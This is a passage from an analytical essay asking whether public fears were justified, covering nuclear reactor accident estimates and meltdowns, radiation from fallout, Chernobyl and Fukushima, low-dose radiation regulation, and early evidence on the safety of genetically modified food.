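Lewis and his colleagues could not tell whether Rasmussen's estimate of one in 20,000 was too high or too low. Rasmussen's team had probably underestimated some common causes, such as earthquakes and fires, but it had also given plant staff little credit for the kind of improvisation that saved Browns Ferry. Lewis's group was certain only that the team had greatly understated its uncertainty, a point Lewis repeated in a television interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*. The group thought well of event trees and fault trees and wanted regulators to use them more, but it criticized the executive summary, which it described as written for the public in a "soothing tone".

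Analysts working for the nuclear industry accepted part of this criticism. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, by Science Applications, Inc., agreed that the study's error bars were much too small, but argued that the team had most likely overestimated the risk by a factor of 12 and could not have underestimated it by more than a factor of four. The Electric Power Research Institute, the industry's research body, conceded that the team might have understated its uncertainty but doubted that it had done so "greatly", according to *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper named after the study's official number.

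On 18 January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted the review's findings. Its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement in which the commission withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary. The commission no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable, and it told its staff to send out the study only with the review attached. It kept using the method to compare one accident with another. The commission's lawyer, Lewis (1979), a different Lewis from the review group's chairman, passed on a staff survey of how regulators had used the study. They had relied heavily on it in only a few decisions, but most of their letters about it had not properly explained how uncertain its results were.

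The executive summary was therefore falsely reassuring, whatever the true risk. The commission deserves some credit for setting up a critical review and accepting it within five months, but by then the summary had been circulating for more than three years.

### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, at four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Kemeny (1979), in *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened*, called this an "extremely small and unimportant malfunction". The reactor shut itself down, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure but then stuck open. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. Misled by their instruments, the operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted,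 but the containment held and little radioactivity escaped.

Rasmussen's team had reassured the public about reactors, but in the same study it had warned engineers about accidents of this kind, in which a small leak combines with human error. Six months before the accident, Lewis's group had complained that regulators were not acting on the warning.

The accident did not prove that the team's estimate of one in 20,000 per reactor per year was wrong. American reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years since the team published it, so if it was right, the chance of a melt in that time was about 1%. At the team's upper bound of three in 10,000, the chance was about 6%. Either the country had been unlucky or the true risk was higher than the best estimate.

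President Carter appointed twelve people to investigate the accident at Three Mile Island, with John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, as chairman. Their opinions ranged from strongly pro-nuclear to strongly anti-nuclear. Their report (President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, 1979) concluded that the main problems lay with people and organisations, not equipment. Designers and regulators had concentrated on the most dramatic failures, such as a huge pipe breaking, which the equipment has to handle automatically. They had paid much less attention to small failures, which are more common and which operators have to understand and correct.

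The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island traced this neglect partly to the industry's good record. After years in which nuclear plants had not visibly hurt any member of the public, "the belief that nuclear power plants are sufficiently safe grew into a conviction". The commission thought this conviction explained why people had not taken steps that could have prevented the accident. One senior regulator used the word "mindset" five times in ten minutes of testimony, for instance to describe the assumption that an operator could only make things better. The commission looked closely at only one utility, its suppliers and the regulator, so it could not say how far the rest of the industry shared this attitude. But it did find that believing a plant was safe could make it less safe, and later events in Japan supported this.

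### Chernobyl

In February 1986 *Soviet Life*, a magazine the Soviet government published for American readers, quoted Vitali Sklyarov, Ukraine's minister of power, as saying that the odds of a meltdown were one in 10,000 years. On 26 April that year, a reactor at Chernobyl, in Ukraine, exploded.

The Chernobyl reactor's design was partly to blame for the accident. In most reactors, the cooling water also keeps the chain reaction going, so if the water boils away, the reaction slows down. At Chernobyl, graphite blocks kept the reaction going and the water absorbed some of the neutrons that drive it, so boiling could speed it up. During a safety test, the operators let the power fall very low and pulled out nearly all the control rods, which slow the reaction. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the rods went back in, but their graphite tips raised the power for the first few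 seconds. The surge blew the reactor apart, and it had no full containment to hold the debris.

Soviet specialists had seen signs of both problems. A reactor of the same type near Leningrad had suffered fuel damage in 1975, and physicists testing another in Lithuania in 1983 had noticed that the rods could raise the power. Nobody gave the operators at Chernobyl a clear warning. In 1986 Soviet officials blamed the operators, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers largely accepted this. In 1992 the advisers put more weight on the reactor's design and on how Soviet institutions handled safety.

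Sklyarov may not have known about the earlier incidents. Even so, the Soviet assurance was worse than the American executive summary. Rasmussen's team published its reasoning, so critics could find its mistakes, while the Soviet Union kept secret the evidence that would have contradicted the minister.

### Fukushima

For decades, Japanese utilities and officials told towns near nuclear plants that a severe accident could not happen there. Japanese critics call this claim the "safety myth". On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The reactors shut down, but nuclear fuel keeps producing heat long after a shutdown, and cooling it depended on emergency generators. About fifty minutes after the earthquake, a tsunami flooded most of the generators. Over the next few days, three reactors melted down.

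According to TEPCO's own timeline (2012), the company planned for a tsunami of about 3.1 metres, the height of the largest on record, when it applied to build the Fukushima Daiichi plant in 1966. The 2011 tsunami reached around 14 metres. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers had calculated that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, but managers asked for more research instead of building defences.

After the accident, TEPCO at first claimed that it could not have prepared for such a tsunami. In October 2012 it admitted that "it was possible to take action" on the basis of earlier tsunami estimates, CBS News reported. According to the German broadcaster DW, the company said it had not acted because it feared that introducing measures against severe accidents would force it to shut its plants until the measures were ready. It also worried that people living nearby would conclude that the plants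 were unsafe, and that the measures would "add momentum to anti-nuclear movements". Two months later TEPCO added that it had thought it would be hard to call a plant "completely safe" after accepting that the plant needed such measures.

TEPCO had promised the public that no severe accident could happen, so preparing for one would have contradicted that promise. The admission came from a task force whose job was to win back trust, and TEPCO had reason to sound contrite because it wanted permission to restart its reactors. But an independent commission set up by the Japanese parliament had already called the disaster "man-made" in July 2012, after months of hearings.

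Many people feared that the companies and officials in charge of reactors could not be trusted. They were right about TEPCO and the Soviet authorities, but only partly right about the industry as a whole. At Browns Ferry, plant staff rescued a situation that others' carelessness had created. The Onagawa plant, run by a different Japanese company, was closer to the centre of the 2011 earthquake than TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi plant and faced a tsunami of about 13 metres. Its builders had put it on higher ground, and it shut down safely.

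### Predicted and observed meltdowns

Five large power reactors have melted down: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. Power reactors worldwide have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. If the 1975 estimate applied to all these reactors, there should have been about one meltdown, or about six at the estimate's upper bound of three per 10,000 reactor-years.

Rasmussen's team made its estimate for American light-water reactors, which use ordinary water both to cool the core and to sustain the reaction. The reactors at Three Mile Island and Fukushima were light-water reactors, but Chernobyl's was a different type. The table compares the estimate with three groups of reactors, using rounded figures for reactor-years.

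| Reactors | Reactor-years | Melts expected at 1 in 20,000 | Melts expected at 3 in 10,000 | Reactors melted | Separate accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All power reactors | 20,000 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Light-water reactors | 16,000 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 4 | 2 |
| American reactors | 5,000 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |

In every row, four or five times as many reactors have melted as the team's best estimate implies, but fewer than its upper bound allows. Three independent melts at Fukushima would be strong evidence against the estimate, but a single tsunami caused all three, so statistically they are closer to one event. If they are counted as one accident and the true rate were one in 20,000, the chance of two or more accidents among light-water reactors by now would be about 19%, and the chance of three or more among all reactors about 8%. The record suggests that the best estimate was too low,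 but does not prove it.

The two accidents among light-water reactors are much harder to reconcile with the industry analysts' view that Rasmussen had overestimated the risk twelvefold. If the analysts were right, the chance of two such accidents would have been about one in 500. The judgment of Lewis's group holds up best, because it refused to say whether the estimate was too high or too low and insisted that the uncertainty was larger than Rasmussen's team admitted.

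The count leaves out several smaller or experimental reactors in which some fuel melted, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. Including them would raise the rate, though most of these accidents damaged only a small part of the core. But reactors have probably become safer, and regulators changed their rules after Three Mile Island and again after Fukushima. In 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also drafted a new study of severe accidents at five American plants that improved on Rasmussen's work. With the 440 or so reactors operating today, three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years would mean one somewhere in the world about every 15 years. The rate estimated in 1975 would mean one about every 45 years.

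Serious accidents did happen, as people had feared. Rasmussen's team calculated that 100 American reactors would have a one in 200 chance of a meltdown each year, so even people who accepted his figure should have expected one eventually.

### Did the accidents kill thousands?

People often feared that a meltdown would kill thousands of people at once, and some respondents in *Rating the Risks* expected far more deaths. Accidents have not borne this out. Nobody died from the accident at Three Mile Island. About 30 workers and firefighters died within a few months at Chernobyl, and no one died quickly from radiation at Fukushima, although cancers and evacuations add to the toll of both disasters. Rasmussen's team expected only one meltdown in 170 to kill more than ten people quickly. The five meltdowns at these three plants are too few to show that the worst case is as rare as the team thought,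 but they do show that a meltdown does not usually kill thousands of people at once.

Other ways of making electricity have killed many people at once. In August 1975, two months before the team published its final report, a typhoon destroyed the Banqiao dam and dozens of others in China, and tens of thousands of people died. The team had warned of the same danger in California, where a 1971 earthquake almost broke the Van Norman dam above Los Angeles. The team estimated that a collapse could have killed 70,000 people or more.

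Most deaths from generating electricity, however, come one at a time, through air pollution. Lewis's group had urged the government to assess the risks of other power sources too, because nobody can decide what to build from a figure for reactors alone. In *The Lancet* in 2007, Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson compared power sources in Europe and estimated about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour for coal, 18 for oil, 3 for gas and less than 0.1 for nuclear power. A terawatt-hour is roughly the electricity 150,000 Europeans use in a year.

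These numbers come from models of how pollution affects health, and a coal plant with good filters does less damage than the average one. Estimates of the cancer deaths Chernobyl will eventually cause also vary, mostly from a few thousand to a few tens of thousands. But these uncertainties are too small to close the gap. Reactors have produced around 100,000 terawatt-hours in all, so nuclear power would have to have killed about 300,000 people to be as deadly as gas, and 2.5 million to be as deadly as coal. Wind and solar power are about as safe as nuclear power, so safety is a reason to prefer reactors to coal and gas, but not to wind or solar farms.

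### What closing reactors cost

After Fukushima, Germany closed eight reactors within months and shut the last three in April 2023. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in a 2019 working paper that coal, gas and imported electricity had replaced most of the lost nuclear power, and that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. They put the total cost at about $12 billion a year, most of it from these deaths. If they are right, the closures did more harm every few years than all the world's reactor accidents have done through their immediate effects.

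After the accident, Japan's utilities took every reactor offline and replaced their output with electricity generated from imported fuel, which raised prices. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi found that people used less heating as a result, and calculated that this caused more than a thousand extra deaths from cold in 21 large cities between 2011 and 2014.

Both estimates depend on what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. Germany could have closed coal plants first, and some supporters of the closures argue that the decision to give up nuclear power helped build support for wind and solar power. Someone could also accept the estimates and still want the reactors closed, for example because gradual deaths from pollution seem less terrible to them than evacuating a city. But if the main concern is how many people die, it is hard to defend closing working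 reactors while coal plants keep running.

### Public opinion since Fukushima

Wellock concludes that Rasmussen's numbers did not persuade the public, whose support for nuclear power fell throughout the 1970s. Support has risen in recent years. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 59% of American adults favoured building more nuclear plants, up from 43% in 2020. In Japan, a February 2023 poll by the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* found 51% in favour of restarting idle reactors and 42% against, the first majority for restarting since the Fukushima accident. When Germany closed its last reactors two months later, 59% of respondents to a poll for the broadcaster ARD thought it was the wrong decision.

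Energy prices had jumped after Russia invaded Ukraine, and climate change had given people another reason to want electricity without fossil fuels. Experts had not won people over with a new safety estimate. Some people who now support nuclear power may fear an accident as much as they did before, but have decided that the alternatives are worse.

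## Were people wrong to fear radiation?

Only some of the harms people feared from radiation have occurred. Radioactive iodine from Chernobyl gave thousands of children thyroid cancer, after Soviet officials had blamed residents' worries on "radiophobia". Fallout from American bomb tests probably caused thousands of thyroid cancers too. But mass illness from radiation has not appeared around Fukushima, where the evacuation has killed far more people than the radiation.

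### What the Atomic Energy Commission told people downwind

The United States exploded nearly 100 nuclear weapons above ground in Nevada between 1951 and 1962. In 1955, the Atomic Energy Commission published *Atomic Test Effects in the Nevada Test Site Region*, a booklet that told people living near the site, "Your best action is not to be worried about fall-out." It said the tests had not exposed anyone in the region to hazardous amounts of radiation or made any crops or water supplies dangerous. It told prospectors not to be bothered if their Geiger counters were "going crazy", because official monitors would tell people if the fallout mattered.

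The commission took some precautions. It promised taller test towers to reduce fallout, and told people they might have to stay indoors for a few hours, as residents of St. George, Utah, had done. It set the limit for neighbours at a quarter of the test workers' limit because neighbours had not chosen the exposure and included young children and pregnant women. Even so, the new limit of 3.9 roentgens a year was almost forty times what American rules now allow the public.

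The booklet does not mention cancer. The commission described skin burns, radiation sickness and inherited changes, and assured readers that the body repairs small doses almost as fast as it receives them. The booklet also left out milk, which turned out to be the main way fallout reached people. Iodine-131, a radioactive form of iodine, settled on grass, cows ate the grass, and children drank the milk. The thyroid gland in the neck collects iodine, and because a child's thyroid is small, the same amount of iodine gives it a larger dose than an adult's.

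In 1955 scientists did not fully understand the effects of iodine-131, so the commission could not have known the size of this danger. But in 1950 two New York doctors, B. J. Duffy and P. J. Fitzgerald, had reported that about a third of a group of children with thyroid cancer had received X-ray treatment as infants. In October 1957, after a fire in a reactor at Windscale in England, British authorities banned the sale of milk from nearby farms because of iodine-131. The American commission had enough evidence to mention cancer as a possibility, so its advice was false reassurance.

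Ranchers also had reason to distrust the Atomic Energy Commission. More than 4,000 sheep died in Utah and Nevada after the 1953 nuclear tests, and the commission blamed poor feeding and cold weather. In 1982 a federal judge ruled that the government had deceived the court in the ranchers' earlier lawsuit, but an appeals court overturned the ruling.

Some people also blamed the tests for the unusual weather in the spring of 1953. Weather Bureau and military experts reviewed the records and found no sign of an effect. The commission pointed out that it often held tests in calm spells between storms, so strong winds would naturally follow.

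### Cancers from the Nevada tests

In the early 1980s Congress ordered an estimate of how much iodine-131 Americans had received. The National Cancer Institute published it in October 1997, after newspapers reported that it was still unpublished about six years after scientists had done most of the work. The institute had measurements from fewer than 100 places nationwide, and even there it had to calculate the iodine from readings of total radioactivity. It then estimated how much iodine had passed into milk and how much milk people drank.

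The average thyroid dose was about 0.02 gray for the whole population and 0.1 gray for a large part of those under 20. A gray is a unit of radiation energy absorbed by the body, and 0.02 gray is roughly what the thyroid receives from natural radiation in twenty years. In a separate memorandum, the institute estimated that the fallout would cause 49,000 extra thyroid cancers over people's lifetimes, with a range of 11,300 to 212,000.

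Two committees reviewed the work in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Exposure of the American People to Iodine-131 from Nevada Nuclear-Bomb Tests* (1999). They thought the estimates of average doses were about right, but that those for single counties were too uncertain to be used to work out a person's own risk. They also thought the true number of cancers was probably in the lower part of the estimated range, because cancer records showed little sign of an increase. The calculation assumed that even the smallest dose adds some risk, and most Americans had received small doses. The committees thought a small minority had received significant doses: young children who regularly drank milk from backyard cows or goats.

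Richard Klausner, the institute's director, explained why an excess would be hard to find. According to CancerNetwork, he expected the children of the period to develop about 500,000 thyroid cancers anyway, so an extra 49,000 would be a rise of about a tenth. Nobody knows the normal number precisely enough to detect a rise of that size, because doctors have become much better at finding thyroid cancer and many of the same children had medical X-rays.

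The type of thyroid cancer linked to radiation is rarely fatal, and 90% of patients are alive 30 years after diagnosis. But fallout may have caused deadlier cancers too. In *JAMA* in 1990, Walter Stevens and colleagues compared 1,177 people in Utah who had died of leukaemia with 5,330 who had died of other causes. They found a weak link with fallout overall, and a stronger one for acute leukaemia in people who were under 20 at the time of the tests. These results rest on few cases. People were partly right to fear that fallout would cause cancer. Fallout probably caused thousands of cancers, but most people who lived downwind did not become ill from it.

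Congress set up a radiation compensation scheme in 1990. An extension in July 2025 doubled the payment to people who lived downwind of nuclear tests, from $50,000 to $100,000, according to Roll Call's *Reconciliation law offers radiation compensation to more people* (2025). The extension also added people in New Mexico, where the first atomic bomb exploded in 1945. Applicants need only show that they lived in an affected area for long enough and later developed a listed disease, according to the Department of Justice's *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act* page. Claims are due by the end of 2027. By 27 April 2026 the department had approved 1,539 of the 11,357 downwind claims filed since the extension and denied none, according to its *Awards to Date 04/27/2026* (2026).

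A payment does not show that fallout made someone ill, since applicants do not have to prove the cause. The Congressional Research Service's *The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA)* notes that a National Research Council report on fallout did not support a wider downwind area. But a cancer caused by radiation cannot be told apart from any other, so a scheme that required proof would pay almost no one.

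### "Radiophobia" after Chernobyl

After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, people in the contaminated parts of Belarus, Ukraine and Russia complained of tiredness, headaches and sick children. Soviet officials and radiation specialists often blamed "radiophobia", an irrational fear of radiation. But the authorities kept maps of the contamination secret for almost three years, so residents could not check how much radiation they were living with.

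In 1989 the Soviet government asked for an outside assessment, and the International Atomic Energy Agency organised the International Chernobyl Project. Its doctors examined about 1,350 people from contaminated villages and from similar villages that had escaped most of the fallout. In 1991 the project reported a great deal of anxiety, and much illness in both groups, but no disorders that it could attribute directly to radiation.

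The project also warned that thyroid doses in children might later produce a detectable rise in tumours, but the rise had already begun. In September 1992 Vasily Kazakov and two other Belarusian doctors reported in *Nature* that childhood thyroid cancer in Belarus had risen from an average of four cases a year in 1986–89 to 55 in 1991. The project could hardly have detected this, because Belarus had more than two million children, and even in 1991 a doctor would have had to examine tens of thousands of them to expect to find one case.

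Several scientists questioned the report in letters to *Nature*, including Itsuzo Shigematsu, who had chaired the project's advisory committee. They suggested that doctors were finding more cancers because they were looking harder. The cancers had also appeared sooner than experts expected, and patients treated with iodine-131 had shown little extra cancer, although most of them were adults.

The doubters' question was fair, and researchers could test it. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so children born from 1987 onwards were not exposed to it, although they grew up in the same places with the same doctors as older children. In 2001, Yoshisada Shibata and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that they had screened schoolchildren in the Gomel region of Belarus and found 31 thyroid cancers among 9,720 born in the years before the accident and none among 9,472 born between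 1987 and 1989. The first group was a little older, and thyroid cancer becomes more common with age, but a few years' difference could not explain a gap that wide.

The United Nations committee on the effects of radiation (UNSCEAR) later counted about 19,000 thyroid cancers between 1991 and 2015 among people who were under 18 at the time of the Chernobyl accident and lived in the affected areas. In 2018 it attributed about a quarter of these cases, or nearly 5,000, to radiation, with a range from 7% to 50% (about 1,300 to 9,500). The rest reflect better detection and the normal rate of thyroid cancer, which rises as people grow up, so the doubters' explanation accounts for part of the total. By 2005, 15 of the patients had died of thyroid cancer.

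People who feared that Chernobyl would give children cancer were right. Radioactive iodine reached most children through local milk, and avoiding that milk for a few months would have prevented most of the cancers, so warning parents about it would have done more good than telling them not to panic.

Other fears did not come true. Many people expected radiation from the Chernobyl accident to damage children conceived afterwards. In *Science* in 2021, Meredith Yeager and colleagues compared the genomes of 130 people born after the accident with those of their parents, who had worked on the clean-up or lived nearby. They found no rise in new mutations. A sample of 130 cannot rule out a very small effect, but the result counts against the widespread harm that people expected.

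In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of eight UN bodies and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, called mental health effects "the largest public health problem" the accident had caused so far. It cited studies in which people from affected areas had twice the normal level of anxiety and were three or four times as likely to report physical symptoms that doctors could not explain. Fear did make people ill, so the officials who spoke of radiophobia were partly right. But radiation was not all that people feared. Hundreds of thousands had lost their homes, the Soviet economy had collapsed, and the authorities had lied to them. The officials were wrong to blame fear for every complaint, including some from families whose children had cancer.

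### Fukushima and the cost of leaving

The 2011 accident at Fukushima released much less radioactive material over land than Chernobyl did, and the authorities stopped the sale of contaminated milk within days. UNSCEAR estimated that infants in the evacuated areas received average thyroid doses of at most about 0.03 gray, while people evacuated from around Chernobyl averaged about 0.5 gray. In 2021 it reported finding no harm to residents' health that it could attribute directly to radiation, and said it did not expect a discernible rise in cancer.

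Fukushima Prefecture offered thyroid ultrasound scans to everyone who had been 18 or under at the time of the nuclear accident. In the first round of about 300,000 scans, doctors found more than 100 confirmed or suspected cancers, far more than the usual rate would predict. In 2015 the epidemiologist Toshihide Tsuda and colleagues argued that screening could not account for so many.

Most experts disagree with Tsuda, for good reasons. Scans can pick up tiny tumours that might never cause symptoms, and the cancers at Fukushima appeared almost at once, mainly in teenagers. At Chernobyl they took about four years to become common and affected the youngest children most. Screening, which the *Nature* correspondents wrongly gave as the explanation for the Belarusian cases, probably does explain the Japanese ones. The fear that radiation would make large numbers of people ill at Fukushima has not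 come true, although in 2018 the Japanese government recognised one worker's death from lung cancer as work-related.

The evacuation did cause deaths. More than 150,000 people left their homes, and the prefecture has since recognised more than 2,300 "disaster-related" deaths, from causes such as interrupted medical care, exhausting journeys and suicide. The earthquake and tsunami directly killed roughly 1,600 people there. The 2,300 figure is only a rough measure of the deaths caused by the nuclear evacuation, because local panels decide which deaths qualify, partly so that families can receive payments, and some of the dead had lost their homes to the tsunami.

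Old people suffered most. Shuhei Nomura and colleagues found in 2013 that death rates at five nursing homes rose to 2.7 times their previous level after the homes evacuated their residents. Results differed widely between the homes, and in one the rate did not rise, so a careful evacuation may be far less dangerous than a hurried one.

The government moved people out of places where they might receive more than 20 millisieverts in a year. A millisievert is a thousandth of a sievert, a unit of radiation dose based on likely harm. Radiation experts' rule of thumb is that one sievert adds about 5 percentage points to the chance of dying of cancer, so 20 millisieverts adds about one in 1,000, with death usually coming decades later. For a frail person of 85, the journey was much more dangerous than staying. But it was reasonable for families with small children near the plant to leave in the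 first days, because nobody knew how much more radiation would escape.

### How a real excess can go unseen

When UNSCEAR says that it expects no discernible rise in cancer, it means that any extra cancers would be too few to detect. Suppose 100,000 people each receive 10 extra millisieverts, about three years' worth of natural radiation. Around 20,000 of them would die of cancer anyway. By the same rule of thumb, the radiation would add 50 deaths. But the number of cancer deaths in a group that size typically varies by about 126 in either direction by chance, so an extra 50 would not stand out. To detect the effect of this dose reliably, researchers would need to follow about 2.5 million people who had received it and know their normal cancer death rate almost exactly.

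In E&E News' *NRC considers eliminating half century old radiation standard* (2026), the nuclear engineer Steven Biegalski argues that there is "really no evidence" of harm at the doses American rules allow. That is a fair description of the lowest doses, but studies would find no evidence of harm at the public limit of one millisievert a year even if that dose were harmful.

### The dispute over small doses

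Regulators use the linear no-threshold model to estimate harm they can't observe. They measure how cancer risk rises with dose among people who received large doses, mainly survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan, and draw a straight line down to zero. Under this model, half the dose carries half the risk, and even the smallest dose carries some.

Among the survivors, risk is roughly proportional to dose down to about 100 millisieverts. Below that, chance and small biases hide any pattern. Supporters of the straight line argue that a single particle of radiation can damage DNA and that cells do not always repair the damage. They also have newer evidence from a 2023 *BMJ* study by David Richardson and colleagues of about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States. Deaths from solid cancers rose with dose, and the rise per unit of dose was no smaller among workers who had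 received less than 100 milligrays (for this kind of radiation, about the same as 100 millisieverts). Smoking could distort such results, although the researchers found a similar pattern when they left out lung cancer.

Critics of the straight-line model of radiation risk reply that cells repair small amounts of damage well, so the line should bend downwards at low doses or stop at a safe threshold. The French academies of science and medicine took this view in 2005. Some critics also believe that low doses are good for people, an idea called hormesis. The critics are right that the line can mislead when people apply it to tiny doses across huge populations. Estimates of Chernobyl's eventual deaths differ mostly because some researchers count tiny doses spread across Europe and others don't.

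In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider the model, which his order described as lacking "sound scientific basis", according to the American Institute of Physics. In 2021 the commission had rejected petitions to drop the model. In response to the order, it published a proposed rule in July 2026, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, which kept the model because the commission found too little evidence to refute it and no accepted alternative. The commission also cited a 2020 analysis which concluded that any threshold would be no higher than 10 millisieverts, a fifth of what a worker may receive in a year.

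But the commission proposed to abandon a principle built on the model, that operators must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" even when doses are already under the limit. It argued that operators had come to reduce tiny doses at any cost. Under the proposal, operators would instead take set precautions as doses approached the limits. The general limits would stay the same, though operators could apply for higher public limits in particular cases. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* objects that the commission is weakening protection while accepting the science behind it. The commission expects the industry to save about $9.5 million a year, which suggests the current burden is modest, though it could not put a price on every benefit.

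The Department of Energy had already dropped the principle from its own rules. The commission was still preparing to do so in late August (Brumfiel, 2026, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule*), and AIP had been told to expect final rules in November.

It is still unknown whether even the smallest dose of radiation can cause cancer. American regulators still base their limits on the assumption that it can, so the fear is not a superstition. If the assumption is right, though, one extra millisievert adds about one in 20,000 to a person's chance of dying of cancer, which is normally about one in five.

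## Were people wrong to fear genetically modified food?

Fears that GM food would make people ill have so far proved wrong, but worries about what GM crops would do to farming have been more accurate. Weeds and insects have adapted, GM plants have turned up where they weren't wanted, and two companies now sell most of America's maize and soybean seed.

A GM crop carries genes that scientists have altered or added in a laboratory, often from another species. Farmers planted 1.7 million hectares of GM crops in 1996 and 185 million in 2016, according to *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us* (Mohorčich, 2018). *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a review by America's national science academies, found only two added traits in widespread use in 2015. One protects the plant from insects, usually through genes from a soil bacterium, *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt), that let the plant make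 a protein that kills certain caterpillars or beetles. The other lets the plant survive a herbicide, so a farmer can spray the whole field and kill only the weeds.

That herbicide is most often glyphosate, which Monsanto began selling as Roundup in the 1970s, about twenty years before it sold GM seed. Farmers use glyphosate with many GM crops, but it is not a product of gene transfer, so moving genes between species could be harmless even if glyphosate causes cancer.

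### Has anyone become ill?

A National Academies committee chaired by the entomologist Fred Gould examined more than 900 studies and found no good evidence that foods from GM crops were riskier to eat than foods from conventional ones. The committee relied partly on chemical analyses and animal feeding experiments, though it thought many of those experiments were too small to support firm conclusions, according to The New York Times' *Genetically Engineered Crops Are Safe, Analysis Finds* (2016).

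The committee also compared disease rates in North America, where people had eaten GM ingredients since 1996, with rates in Britain and the rest of Western Europe, where people had eaten very little of them. If the food caused a common disease, North American rates should have risen faster than European ones. The committee found no such pattern for cancer, obesity, diabetes, kidney disease, autism or food allergies. Coeliac disease, an immune reaction to gluten, had become more common in the United States, but the rise began before GM crops arrived, and Britain had a similar rise.

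This comparison can rule out a large effect on a common disease, but not a small one. Diets, medical care and diagnostic practices differ between the two continents in many ways, and any of these differences could hide a slight increase. Most Americans also eat GM crops as oil, syrup or meat from animals that ate GM feed, so the data are weaker evidence about eating the whole plant.

Farm animals eat far more genetically modified food than people do. Alison Van Eenennaam and Amy Young reviewed American livestock records from 1983 to 2011, covering more than 100 billion animals, and found no worsening in health or growth after farmers switched to GM feed. Farmers slaughter most of these animals young, so the records cannot show much about diseases that develop slowly.

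European governments had less reason than American companies to want favourable findings on GM crops, but their scientists reached the same conclusion. In 2010 the European Commission summarised more than 130 research projects it had funded over 25 years, involving more than 500 independent research groups. The main finding was that GM crops are not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred crops.

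A particular GM crop could be dangerous even if GM foods are not dangerous in themselves. In the 1990s the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred put a gene from Brazil nuts into soybeans to make them more nutritious as animal feed. Julie Nordlee and colleagues tested the beans with blood from people with Brazil nut allergies and found in 1996 that the gene had transferred the allergen to the soybeans. Pioneer abandoned the soybean before selling any. People who worried about new allergens had identified a real risk of GM food, though in this case testing detected it.

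After thirty years and billions of meals, the fear that GM food on the market would make people ill is not borne out.

### Pusztai's potatoes and Séralini's rats

Two scientists did more than any others to convince people that GM food was dangerous. In August 1998 Árpád Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Research Institute in Scotland, said on British television that experimental GM potatoes had stunted rats' growth and weakened their immune systems. The potatoes contained an insect-killing protein from snowdrops. His institute suspended him within days, stopped him from talking to the press and did not renew his contract.

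The Royal Society reviewed the data in 1999 and concluded that Pusztai had designed, carried out and analysed the work badly. He had used only a few rats for each diet. The GM potatoes also contained less protein than the ordinary ones, so the rats' diets differed in more than the added gene. *The Lancet* nonetheless published part of the work that October. Pusztai and a colleague, Stanley Ewen, had fed groups of six rats for ten days and reported changes in the lining of the gut, which they attributed partly to the process of genetic modification. They could not separate the effect of genetic modification from other causes with so few rats and such different potatoes.

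The criticism was sound, but the institute's treatment of Pusztai looked like a cover-up to anyone who suspected one. Viewers had watched a scientist raise a concern and then lose his job. Repeating the experiment properly and publishing the results, whatever they were, would have been more persuasive.

Gilles-Éric Séralini, a biologist at the University of Caen in France, published his study in *Food and Chemical Toxicology* in September 2012, including photographs of rats with very large tumours. His team had given 200 rats various amounts of glyphosate-tolerant maize, Roundup or both for two years, and reported more tumours and earlier deaths. Reporters who wanted to see the paper before publication had to promise not to consult other scientists about it.

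Séralini's team had ten females in each group, including a single control group. By the start of the last month, three of the ten control females had tumours, compared with five to eight in the treated groups. But rats of this strain often develop tumours as they age, whatever they eat. If half of them do, a group of ten untreated rats would have three or fewer with tumours about 17% of the time, and almost any other group would look unhealthy by comparison. International guidelines for cancer tests call for at least 50 animals of each sex per group. The harm also did not rise steadily with the dose, which one would expect if the maize or the herbicide had caused it.

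The journal retracted Séralini's paper in November 2013 because the results were inconclusive, though the editor found no fraud. Another journal republished it in 2014. The European Union then paid for a larger two-year study of the same maize, with 50 rats of each sex per group, and in 2019 Pablo Steinberg and colleagues reported no harmful effects. This better experiment showed that Séralini's critics had been right.

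### Plants that turned up where they shouldn't

In 1998 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approved StarLink, a Bt maize made by Aventis, as animal feed but not as human food. StarLink's insect-killing protein broke down slowly in heat and digestion, as many food allergens do, and the agency could not rule out that some people would be allergic to it. Aventis was supposed to keep the maize out of human food.

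In September 2000 a coalition of campaign groups announced that it had found StarLink in taco shells from an American supermarket. Kraft recalled the shells, and other companies then recalled about 300 products, although farmers had planted StarLink on less than 1% of the country's maize fields. The campaigners had noticed the problem before the regulators or Aventis did.

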